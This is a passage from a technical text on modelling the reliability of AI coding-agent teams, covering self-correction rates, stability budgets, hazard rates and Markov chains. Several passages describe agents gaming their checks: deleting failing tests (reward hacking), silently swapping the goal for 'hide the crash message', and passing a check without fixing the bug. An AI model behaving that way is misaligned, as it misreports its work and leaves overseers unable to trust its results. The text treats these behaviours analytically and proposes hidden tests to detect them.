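When 80 percent of answers are correct, revision raises accuracy only if it is more than four times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one. At 95 percent, it must be more than 19 times as likely.

If $c$ and $e$ stay constant, repeated rounds bring accuracy towards $c/(c+e)$, the level at which fixes and spoiled answers balance. Each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and this level by $1-c-e$. The next table uses illustrative values of $a=0.8$ for starting accuracy and $c=0.2$.

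| Chance of spoiling a correct answer | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| 0.08 | 0.776 | 0.714 |

Accuracy settles to a limit in both cases, but in the second the limit is below the starting accuracy. If $c+e$ is greater than 1, accuracy jumps from one side of the limit to the other on each round.

In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng applied this model to seven language models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of commonsense questions. Self-correction raised accuracy by 3.4 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, and did not change o4-mini's accuracy. It lowered accuracy for the other four, including GPT-5. A spoiling rate of about 0.5 percent separated the language models that lost accuracy from those that did not. The formula helps to explain why this threshold is so low. For example,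 a language model that is right 95 percent of the time and fixes 10 percent of its errors would break even at a spoiling rate of 0.53 percent.

Liu and Meng also tested a prompt that tells a language model to verify its answer first. It cut GPT-4o-mini's spoiling rate from 2 percent to 0 and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. It changed little for language models that were already below the dividing line, as the two-state model predicts. Newer language models have overtaken all seven, so the measured rates are out of date, but the calculation is still useful. Lowering $e$ only stops revision from doing harm. Real gains need a higher $c$, which Liu and Meng think probably has to come from training.

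The two rates also depend on what the scaffold puts in the prompt. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again with the other's worked solution in the prompt. Given Mistral's solutions, Llama fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 correct ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 percent. Given Llama's solutions, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 correct ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 percent. In a separate test, Llama revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, compared with 100 when the prompt also included material written by Mistral. In the bug-repair team, a poor note from the planner could likewise raise the coder's spoiling rate.

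Measuring the rates requires tracking individual answers, because different rates can produce the same totals. Reitich gives the example of an earlier experiment in which self-correction reduced GPT-4's correct answers from 191 to 183 out of 200. Self-correction may have spoiled 8 correct answers and fixed none, or spoiled 17 and fixed all 9 wrong ones.

The assumption that $c$ is constant also fails for code. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tracked GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through up to ten attempts to repair their own programs. The first attempt produced 53 percent of the total improvement in the share of tests passed. A failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if another first draft for the same task had passed. For about 38 percent of the programs that never recovered, the model returned the same wrong program all ten times. This share rose to about 49 percent when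 the prompt included the full history of attempts.

This difference between tasks lowers the limit. Suppose half of the incorrect programs in the first row of the table can never recover, while each of the others has a 0.4 chance of recovering per round. Accuracy after one round is still 0.824, but the limit is 0.857 instead of 0.909. A forecaster who measured only the first round would overestimate the gain from the next twenty. A long job also contains many steps that can each fail, and these need a separate model.

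The source of the error signal matters too. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of the earlier research, found that self-correction worked well with reliable external feedback, but found no study showing that it worked on general tasks with feedback from a prompted language model. The later gain for o3-mini suggests that training has reduced this limitation, but a coder with a good test suite still has a clear advantage over one that only rereads its own work.

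### Agents that change their own controller

Unlike a thermostat, a composite agent may be able to change how it works during a run. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) defines agency as the authority to make such changes. It distinguishes five levels of agency, each including the ones before it, which this section illustrates with the coder.

1. Fixed policy: the coder follows the same procedure every time.
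2. Adaptation and memory: it keeps notes that change how it responds.
3. Selection: it chooses among existing tools and strategies, such as a patch or a rewrite.
4. Workflow: it rearranges the process, for instance by asking for a review before running the tests.
5. Goals and design: it revises the objective itself.

By this definition, a system that runs unattended for years can still be at level 1.

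Engineers have separate methods for proving that a loop remains stable when its parameters drift, when it switches strategies or when its measurements arrive late. Eslami and Yu show that these changes all use up the same margin, which they call a stability budget. Their guarantee holds as long as the margin exceeds the sum of five costs:

$$\gamma > p + g + d + s + w.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the rate at which the loop would reduce its error if the controller and goal stayed fixed and there were no delay. Suppose it is 0.5 per minute. The terms on the right might then be as follows (all numbers are illustrative).

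| Term | What uses up the margin | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Changes to the controller's parameters | 0.10 |
| $g$ | Changes to goals and design | 0.05 |
| $d$ | A total delay of 5 minutes, at 0.02 for each | 0.10 |
| $s$ | A new strategy every 4 minutes, which can multiply the error by 1.5 (ln 1.5 ÷ 4) | 0.10 |
| $w$ | A new workflow every 10 minutes, which can double the error (ln 2 ÷ 10) | 0.07 |

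The total is 0.42, so the condition guarantees stability. If the agent changes strategy every two minutes instead of every four, the total rises to 0.52 and the condition no longer guarantees stability. Five more minutes of delay would have the same effect. The loop might still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Eslami and Yu point out that an agent that always chooses the strategy that looks best at the moment can destabilize a loop by switching too often. So even if each choice is good, as the expected-utility model predicts, the loop may not converge.

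An agent that rewrites its own set-point weakens the guarantee further, because each change of goal uses up some of the margin. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the necessary bounds are hard to verify for language models. Their proof also requires the goal to settle at a fixed value, but that value need not match the original request. If the coder replaces "stop the crash" with "hide the crash message", the loop may converge smoothly on the new goal.

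They suggest having ordinary software check each change the agent proposes. For the bug-repair team, the scaffold could refuse a second change of strategy within ten minutes and any edit to the original request. It can enforce these limits without predicting the language model's behavior. But someone still has to measure how fast the loop reduces errors and how much each change disrupts it.

### Loops without a limit

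A loop also needs a way to end when it doesn't converge. In 2026, researchers searched 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. Their software traced the feedback paths in each project's code, including those from the framework it was built on. It flagged 74 possible cases, and manual review confirmed 68 in 47 projects. That is fewer than one project in a hundred, but the software may have missed others. Some of the confirmed flaws may never cause a runaway loop in use, but one that does can run up large bills or repeat an action such as sending an email.

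A cap limits only the actions it counts, so the cap of 40 calls to the coder would not stop a planner that kept rereading the notes on past repairs without handing over a plan. A cap also does not ensure that the last version is the best. In an experiment with a writer and a critic on 60 test questions, stopping when the drafts no longer changed in meaning used 38 percent less text than a fixed cap, at about the same quality. Picking the best draft with hindsight gave clearly better answers than any practical stopping rule. A scaffold that keeps earlier versions may therefore gain more from comparing them better than from stopping at a better time.

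### What a good regulator needs

Two results from early cybernetics set out what any regulator needs, whatever it is made of. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby presented the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). If a regulator responds in the same way to two different disturbances, the outcomes will differ, so it needs enough different responses to cancel out the disturbances it faces. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the relationship as

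$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K,$$

where $V$ is variety on a logarithmic scale, $E$ stands for the outcomes, $D$ for the disturbances and $R$ for the regulator's responses. $K$ is the variety that passive buffering absorbs. With 12 kinds of bug, 4 kinds of repair and no buffering, at least 12 ÷ 4 = 3 kinds of outcome remain (illustrative).

The law sets a minimum variety of responses, but a regulator that meets it may still choose the wrong ones. A language model can write an almost unlimited number of different edits, so a lack of possible responses rarely limits the coder. A lack of information is more likely to limit it. Ashby's *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) connects the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove. If the coder received only one pass or fail for the whole suite, and could not read the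 code or the bug report, it could distinguish only two situations at each step. This suggests that listing the failing tests should raise $c$, which is easy to check.

Conant and Ashby (1970) proved in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that the simplest optimal regulator always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. This is a narrower result than the title suggests. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Suppose a regulator chooses at random between two responses to the same state, and the responses lead to different outcomes. Always choosing the response with the more common outcome would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower the entropy. An optimal regulator's possible responses to any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so it can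 drop all but one of them.

In the theorem, "model" means only this fixed rule from states to responses. The regulator need not predict anything or contain a picture of the system. Conant and Ashby note that other regulators may do equally well without such a rule, though they call these unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth wrote that their paper had what "may be the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematics paper. Low entropy also means only that outcomes are consistent, so a coder that left every program broken in the same way would count as an optimal regulator.

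*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that applies to any deterministic agent able to keep itself and its surroundings within a set of acceptable states. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on the goal the observer attributes to the agent. So a coder's reliable success is not evidence that it understands the program well enough to handle an unfamiliar bug.

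Conant and Ashby also make a distinction that is more useful for forecasting, between regulators that respond to errors and regulators that respond to the causes of errors. The first kind can never remove all variation, because an error must occur before the regulator acts, while the second could in principle remove it all. A cow in icy air responds to the cause when it starts producing heat as soon as its skin senses the cold, before its blood cools. A coding agent driven by failing tests responds to errors, so agents of this kind are poorly suited to actions they cannot undo.

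### Where the controller model fails

A composite agent's set-point is usually a sentence, rather than a measurable quantity like a thermostat's temperature. The request "Fix the login bug without breaking anything else" does not define how far a program is from satisfying it, and two engineers might disagree about whether a given program does. The test suite provides a number, but that number measures something narrower than the request.

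Engineers can also write an equation for how a room warms up, but no known equation describes how a language model responds to an error message. A forecaster can measure $c$ and $e$, but the results may not hold after the prompt or the mix of tasks changes. Hazard analysis based on control ideas avoids this problem because analysts look for missing or mistimed commands instead of solving equations.

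The worst failure occurs when the agent can affect its own sensor. For example, a coding agent can bring the error signal to zero by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the bug, which is a form of reward hacking. The loop then looks stable, with no overshoot or oscillation, even though it is holding the wrong target. The five levels of agency don't cover this case because Eslami and Yu treat the measurement as a fixed function of the controlled system and external disturbances.

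One way to detect it is to add a second set of tests that the coder can neither read nor change. Suppose, for illustration, that between the first round and the fifth, the share of programs passing the visible tests rises from 70 to 95 percent, while the share passing the hidden ones falls from 68 to 60 percent. Judging by the visible results alone, five more rounds would seem worthwhile, but the hidden results show that the coder is getting worse at repairing the software even as more programs pass the visible tests.

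## Modelling a run as a sequence of steps that can fail

A long job gives an agent many chances to make a mistake it never recovers from. If the chance of such a mistake is the same at every step, that chance alone is enough to predict how often the agent will finish a job of any length.

### A constant hazard rate

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) applied this idea to data from METR, which measures what AI agents can do. METR gave agents 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and compared the results with how long each task took humans. It then estimated each agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizons of the leading agents had been doubling about every seven months.

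The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human working time. Its success rate then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive sample decays:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a human time $t$, and $h$ is the agent's 50 percent horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks should complete 25 percent of two-hour tasks and about 6 percent of four-hour tasks.

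The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80 percent horizon is ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon is about a seventh of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. The formula predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

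We would expect a constant hazard if a task consists of many small subtasks, the agent has to get every one right, and it rarely recovers from a mistake. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25 percent chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies a success rate of about 6 percent at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The graph also pooled people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

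### Did the hazard fall?

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis. Written in terms of the 50 percent horizon, it is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

If $k$ is 1, the hazard is constant. If $k$ is below 1, the hazard falls during the task, and if $k$ is above 1, it rises, as it does for a machine that wears out. Hamilton estimated that $k$ was below 1 for every language model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Better models had a lower hazard at all task lengths but a similar $k$. Ord concluded that an agent's hazard falls during a task.

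METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, $S(t) = 1/(1+(t/h)^\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets how steeply success declines. The next table compares the three curves for a hypothetical agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
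| Log-logistic, $\beta = 1$ | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 20% |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves agree on the success rate for four-hour tasks, but they differ by a factor of 12 on the length of task an agent can complete 99 percent of the time. Ord puts the factor at 20 for the curves fitted to METR's data. The log-logistic curve fitted slightly better, and Ord slightly preferred the Weibull as more plausible in advance, but the data were not enough to choose between them. Anyone who needs 99 percent reliability should therefore measure it instead of extrapolating. For example, if 300 short jobs of one kind all succeed, the failure rate for such jobs is probably below 1 percent.

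### What one success curve cannot show

Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, so a fitted $k$ below 1 does not establish that the hazard falls within a task. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that an agent gets through each hour of an easy task with probability 0.9 and each hour of a hard one with probability 0.3.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
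|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 3% | 38% |

Someone who saw only the averages would infer that 60 percent of runs survive the first hour, 75 percent of those survive the second (45 ÷ 60), and 84 percent of those survive the third. The hazard would seem to fall steeply, although it is constant within each task. Nearly all the successful runs on three-hour tasks are on easy tasks.

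Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) proved that, if tasks may vary in difficulty in any way, a log-logistic curve with slope $\beta$ can arise from tasks that each follow a Weibull curve with any $k$ of at least $\beta$. A slope of 0.8, however precisely measured, is therefore compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Only a slope above 1 shows the direction of the hazard, which in this model must then be rising. The slope is above 1 when the 80 percent horizon is more than a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons are 15 and 59 minutes, which puts the slope almost exactly at 1.

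Zhao's remedy is to run each task at least twice and measure how often both runs succeed. In the example above, both runs of a one-hour task succeed with probability 0.81 if the task is easy and 0.09 if it is hard, an average of 45 percent. This is the same as the success rate for a single run of a two-hour task. When the hazard is constant, surviving one hour twice is as hard as surviving two hours once. The general relationship is

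$$S_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t),$$

where $S_2(t)$ is the chance that two independent runs of a task of length $t$ both succeed. If the hazard rises with $k = 2$, two successes are as likely as one success on a task only 1.4 times as long, because the extra length is the most dangerous part. If it falls with $k = 0.6$, the task has to be 3.2 times as long. Comparing the two curves thus reveals $k$, even though neither curve does so alone.

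METR's data include repeated runs. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that an agent's runs on the same task all had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if runs were independent. Tasks of similar length evidently vary greatly in difficulty for a given agent. When Zhao applied the two-run method, none of more than 600 combinations of model and analysis gave clear evidence of a falling hazard.

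Zhao found some evidence of a rising hazard. Runs launched together might fail together because of a shared fault, so Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. In the older of METR's two data releases, this comparison pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer release, it did so for three of the five models where the comparison was possible. But when Zhao limited the newer data to tasks with measured rather than estimated human times, the result was inconclusive for all ten leading models.

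### When longer tasks make early steps harder

Reading these results as a hazard within a task requires assuming that the first steps of a long task are as easy as they would be if they were the whole task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. For the bug-repair team, it would mean that the coder is no more likely to spoil its first ten edits when a job needs forty edits than when it needs ten. Results recorded only at the end of a task usually cannot reveal a violation, because success would decline faster with length whether early steps became harder in long tasks or later steps were more dangerous.

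Zhao tested the assumption in four experiments, fixing the main analyses of each in advance. A language model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step it had to multiply the current number by a coefficient from one list and add a coefficient from the other. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task, so any difference on the shared steps had to come from the difference in length. Each experiment used 100 new problems, with eight runs of each problem at each length.

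In the first experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Its success rate on identical steps fell by 15.5 percentage points. In two further experiments with the same model, the drop was between 9.5 and 14 points. The success rate of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

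In Qwen3-8B, the longer lists accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. Lengthening them without asking for more answers lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, although it added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). Asking for more answers made little difference. In gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more answers accounted for much of the rest.

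The experiments also measured the hazard within runs of a single length, which does not require the prefix assumption. In the first experiment, the share of 48-step runs with every step right was 49.5 percentage points lower than it would have been if the hazard in each problem's second half had been the same as in its first. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate returned to that of a short task. This suggests that splitting a long repair into parts could help, but only where something, such as a test suite, can verify the intermediate result.

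Zhao's evidence comes from two fairly small models doing one kind of arithmetic without tools. It shows that the prefix assumption can fail, but not that it fails in METR's tasks. A team can test the assumption directly on its own jobs by recording whether the work is still correct at fixed checkpoints, in jobs whose early parts are comparable.

Hazard is easier to measure when every run has the same steps. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) measured it over 84,540 runs of a game based on the marshmallow test, in which children can have one treat now or two later. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a reward of 1, which ended the game, or keep waiting for a reward of 2. Agents ended 17.6 percent of runs early, including 6.2 percent at the start. The hazard seems highest at the start, but these figures again average over a mixture,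 here of eight models and 64 experimental conditions. They therefore fitted a regression that estimates the hazard at each step while adjusting for the model and the conditions. Taking the small reward is a choice rather than a failed step, so these hazards may not carry over to repairing software.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's hazard, its chance of failing at the next step, may depend on its earlier mistakes as well as on how many steps it has taken. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the simplest case, in which every step succeeds with the same probability $p$ and no mistake can be repaired. The agent then has a 50 percent chance of completing ln 0.5 ÷ ln $p$ steps, which is about 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 percent. An improvement that looks negligible on a short test can therefore make an agent useful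 for jobs ten times as long.

They then tested whether $p$ stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

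To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. Many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the record was fully correct, so its length alone lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more wrong answers in the record. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that the model is continuing the pattern in its input, which now includes mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct record almost perfectly but still became less accurate when it contained errors.

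Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In models without such training, removing the old answers from the input reduced it, but asking a model to check its own work did not eliminate it. These are 2025 models, and reasoning before answering is now common, so the effect may be weaker in current agents. However, length still affected both models in Zhao's experiments, even though they also reasoned before answering.

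For the bug-repair team, then, what the scaffold keeps in the prompt can change the hazard. A summary that drops three failed attempts might make the fourth more likely to succeed, unless the coder needs to see them to avoid repeating them.

### An absorbing Markov chain

The bug-repair team often goes back and revises its plan. Survival curves treat a job as moving straight from start to finish, but an absorbing Markov chain can represent these returns. It describes a run as random moves between a few states, ending when the run enters the success or failure state.

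Suppose the team is always either planning or acting. From planning, it moves on to acting with probability 0.9 and fails with probability 0.1. From acting, it returns to planning with probability 0.5, succeeds with probability 0.4 and fails with probability 0.1 (all numbers are illustrative). Let $x$ be the chance of eventual success from planning and $y$ the chance from acting. Then

$$x = 0.9y, \qquad y = 0.4 + 0.5x.$$

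Substituting the second equation into the first gives $x = 0.36 + 0.45x$, so $x = 0.36 ÷ 0.55 = 0.655$. The team fixes about 65 percent of bugs.

With more states, it is easier to use matrices. Let $Q$ contain the probabilities of moving between planning and acting, in that order, and let $r$ contain the probabilities of moving from each directly to success:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.9 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

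The matrix $N$ gives the expected number of visits to each state before the run ends:

$$N = (I-Q)^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.55}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.82 & 1.64 \\ 0.91 & 1.82 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. From the top row of $N$, a job that starts with planning goes through an average of 1.82 rounds of planning and 1.64 rounds of acting. Multiplying $N$ by $r$ gives the chance of success from each state, and the top entry is again 0.655.

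The chain can also predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it. Suppose a new check catches half of the acting failures and sends those jobs back to planning. Acting then leads to planning with probability 0.55 and to failure with probability 0.05, and the team's success rate rises to 0.36 ÷ 0.505 = 0.713. A similar check that instead sent half of the planning failures back for another try would raise it to 0.72. Planning causes slightly more of the failures because every job goes through it at least once.

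Limits on the number of attempts are just as easy to include. In the original chain, 36 percent of jobs succeed on the first round of acting, 52 percent within two rounds and 59 percent within three. If each round is one call to the coder, the chance of reaching the scaffold's limit of 40 calls is less than one in a trillion, so the chain would be wrong if even a few real jobs reached that limit.

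The most likely reason would be that the run violates the Markov chain's main assumption, that the next move depends only on the current state and not on how the run got there. Self-conditioning violates this assumption, and so does a bug that the coder can never fix. One solution is to split a state. Suppose that after the first return to planning, each round of acting succeeds with probability 0.3 and fails with probability 0.2, because the record now contains a failed attempt. Adding separate planning and acting states for these later rounds lowers the predicted success rate from 0.655 to 0.581.

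The choice of states can determine a model's conclusion before any data are collected. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) modelled a language model that works with a verifier, a program that checks mathematically whether software meets its specification. The work goes through four stages. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability $\delta$, and the system tries again after each failed attempt. The expected number of attempts is $4/\delta$, or 8 if $\delta$ is 0.5, and eventual success is certain because the chain has no state for permanent failure. All of their 90,000 or more trials succeeded, but these were simulations that used the same assumptions. The experiments on repeated repair found that, in practice, a model may return the same wrong program ten times in a row.

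### Fitting a chain to records of runs

In the bug-repair example, someone had to choose the states and guess the probabilities. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) estimates both from an agent's logs. The paper's software describes each step by features such as the tool the agent used, whether it was retrying and any error code. It then repeatedly merges the most similar groups of steps, and picks the number of groups that best separates unlike steps. Each group becomes a state, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying.

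The software then counts the moves between states. It adds 1 to each count so that a move it has never observed does not get a probability of zero. With $m$ states, the estimated probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ is

$$\hat{Q}_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+m+2},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of such moves and $c_i$ is the number of all moves out of state $i$. The 2 in the denominator stands for success and failure. With five states and 100 moves out of planning, a move that never occurred gets a probability of 1/107.

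Two tests then check whether a Markov chain is suitable, and the chain has to pass both. The first compares the predicted and actual number of steps that successful runs take. The second checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves prediction enough to justify the extra parameters. Tran-Truong and Le generated 15 sets of runs in which the next move depended on the last two states, and for every set the chain passed the first test but failed the second. A chain can therefore predict when runs succeed and still misrepresent the sequence of states that leads to success.

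The whole method was tested on seven sets of 400 runs, with a chain fitted to half of each set and used to predict the other half. The test compared the predicted and actual share of runs that had succeeded by each step, up to step 50. The largest gap in any set was 5.3 percentage points, and the median across the seven sets was 4.8 points. These gaps are about as large as the 5.8-point gain from the check on acting, so a forecaster comparing a predicted success rate with a later measured one could easily miss such a gain.

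Tran-Truong and Le generated these synthetic runs from absorbing chains, with some noise and some incomplete runs, to imitate well-known agent designs. The experiment shows that the method can recover a chain when one exists. They acknowledge that it doesn't show that real agents behave like one. The bug-repair team could check this for its own jobs by fitting a chain to 200 of them and predicting the next 200.

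Running every job twice would also test whether the bugs are equally hard. If they were, and the success rate were 65.5 percent, both runs would succeed on 43 percent of jobs. If both succeeded on 60 percent, some bugs would have to be much easier than others, and a single chain would be the wrong model for the whole set.

### What a failure rate leaves out

Survival curves and Markov chains forecast how often runs fail, but not how harmful the failures are. In the bug-repair chain, an abandoned job and a release that deletes customers' data both count as failure. Suppose, for illustration, that an abandoned job costs $100, a deletion costs $1 million, and one in a hundred failures from acting is a deletion. Deletions then occur in only 0.16 percent of jobs, but averaged over all jobs they cost about $1,600 per job, compared with $34 for all other failures. Adding a separate state for deletions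 would help, but only if the modeller had thought of them and had enough records to estimate how often such a rare event happens. The chain also treats the planner and the coder as one process, so it cannot predict how errors would spread under a different team design.

These models also assume that an agent takes its steps the same way whether or not they are checked. The forecast of 0.713 depends on the coder behaving as it did before the check was added. Suppose that in the 5 percent of acting rounds in which the check should send a job back, the coder instead finds an edit that passes the check without fixing the bug. The recorded success rate would be 0.405 ÷ 0.55 = 0.736, higher than the forecast, while the share of bugs actually fixed would still be 0.655. To notice this, the forecaster would have to re-estimate the probabilities after adding the check and count successes with tests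 the coder cannot see.

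## Modelling a team of agents as an organization

In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of Cuba after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles there. Most analysts explained moves like this as the choices of a single actor pursuing a goal. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), the political scientist Graham Allison argued that this kind of explanation should be supplemented with two others.

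In Allison's rational model, the blockade was the best available option. It was stronger than doing nothing but less dangerous than an air strike, and it left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In the organizational model, a government is a loose alliance of organizations that each follow standard procedures. Leaders can choose only among procedures that already exist, so the best prediction of what an organization will do tomorrow is what it does today. In the political model, an action results from bargaining between officials with different interests and unequal power, and it may be one that none of them wanted.

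Someone who saw only the moves of a chess game would probably assume that each side had one player. Allison points out that a side's moves might instead come from several groups that each move their own pieces by a fixed routine, or from several players who bargain over every move.

The same puzzle arises if the bug-repair team releases a change that hides a crash message without stopping the crash. On the rational model, the team values a quick release more than a real repair, so it should take more care once the bug report mentions that the customer is about to leave. On the organizational model, a new test for the crash will make a difference, but the warning about the customer won't unless some step in the loop uses it. On the political model, the release was a compromise between a coder prompted to finish and a reviewer prompted to find faults, so a stricter reviewer should change the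 result. All three models explain the release, but a few dozen trials could show which predicts how the team responds to each change.

### Simple rules and unpredictable results

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, found it hard to tell what each of Allison's three models assumes. They classify models by whether there is one decision maker or several, whether the decision makers share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. Allison's organizational and political models can both end up in the same class, with many imperfectly rational decision makers whose goals conflict. Bendor and Hammond thought it would also be useful to study groups whose members want the same thing but each see a different part of the situation. Such groups can still fail to coordinate, and a team of agents built from one language model may often be one of them.

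They also thought that Allison had compared the other models with a weak version of rational choice. It had little room for more than one goal, considered a single moment of choice, and left out uncertainty and the other side's response. They thought the political model had too many variables and neglected hierarchy. Kennedy had appointed his advisers, could dismiss them and, by Allison's own account, made the decision himself. The historian Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, concluded that the 1999 edition of Allison's book still did not explain the crisis and left some of these conceptual problems unresolved.

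The criticism that matters most for forecasting is that simple rules need not produce simple behavior. Suppose the notes on past repairs make the planner a little more likely to repeat a kind of plan that has just worked, and a little less likely to repeat one that has just failed. Patches succeed with probability $p = 0.8$ and rewrites with probability $q = 0.5$ (illustrative). An agent that simply maximized its chance of success would always choose a patch. If the planner adjusts by the same proportion after a success as after a failure, Bendor and Hammond's formula gives the long-run share of patches as

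$$\frac{1-q}{(1-p)+(1-q)} = \frac{0.5}{0.2+0.5} \approx 0.71.$$

The planner will keep choosing rewrites in about 29 percent of jobs. Someone who knows the rule can predict which jobs only if they also know how the recent ones went.

Allison's organizational model drew on Herbert Simon's argument that people have bounded rationality. They cannot list every option or work out every consequence, so they rely on habits and rules and often settle for an option that is good enough. Allison mostly described how routines constrain leaders, but Bendor and Hammond note that for Simon routines also extended what people could do, by freeing their attention for whatever is new. A coding agent whose context window holds only part of a large program has a similar limit, and a routine such as running the test suite after every edit helps it in a similar way. The routine will help least with faults the suite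 does not test for, so a forecaster should look for failures there.

### Five questions about a team

*What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?* (Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig, 2014) defines an organization as a system of several agents with a recognizable boundary and a goal to which its members' work should contribute. Every organization, from a traditional company to Wikipedia, has to solve four problems: dividing its goal into tasks, allocating the tasks to members, rewarding the members for doing them and providing the information they need. To predict how the bug-repair team will behave, we can ask five questions that make this framework more concrete.

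1. Who divides the task? The planner does, before anyone has examined the code. If a bug has two causes, the plan may cover only one. The team should therefore fail more often on bugs with several causes, and letting the planner search the code first should narrow the gap.
2. Who allocates it? The scaffold sends every plan to the coder, which has no way to decline. If the fault is in a server setting, the coder will probably edit the program anyway. These jobs should end in needless code or reach the limit of 40 calls.
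3. What can each member see? Suppose the reviewer receives the plan and the change but not the customer's report. It cannot notice that the planner misread the report, so it will approve good solutions to the wrong problem. Adding the report to its prompt should make this rarer.
4. Who may reject work? The reviewer can reject the coder's change, but nobody can reject the plan. With a bad plan, the coder and the reviewer will exchange versions until the scaffold stops them. Bad plans should be much more common among abandoned jobs than among released ones.
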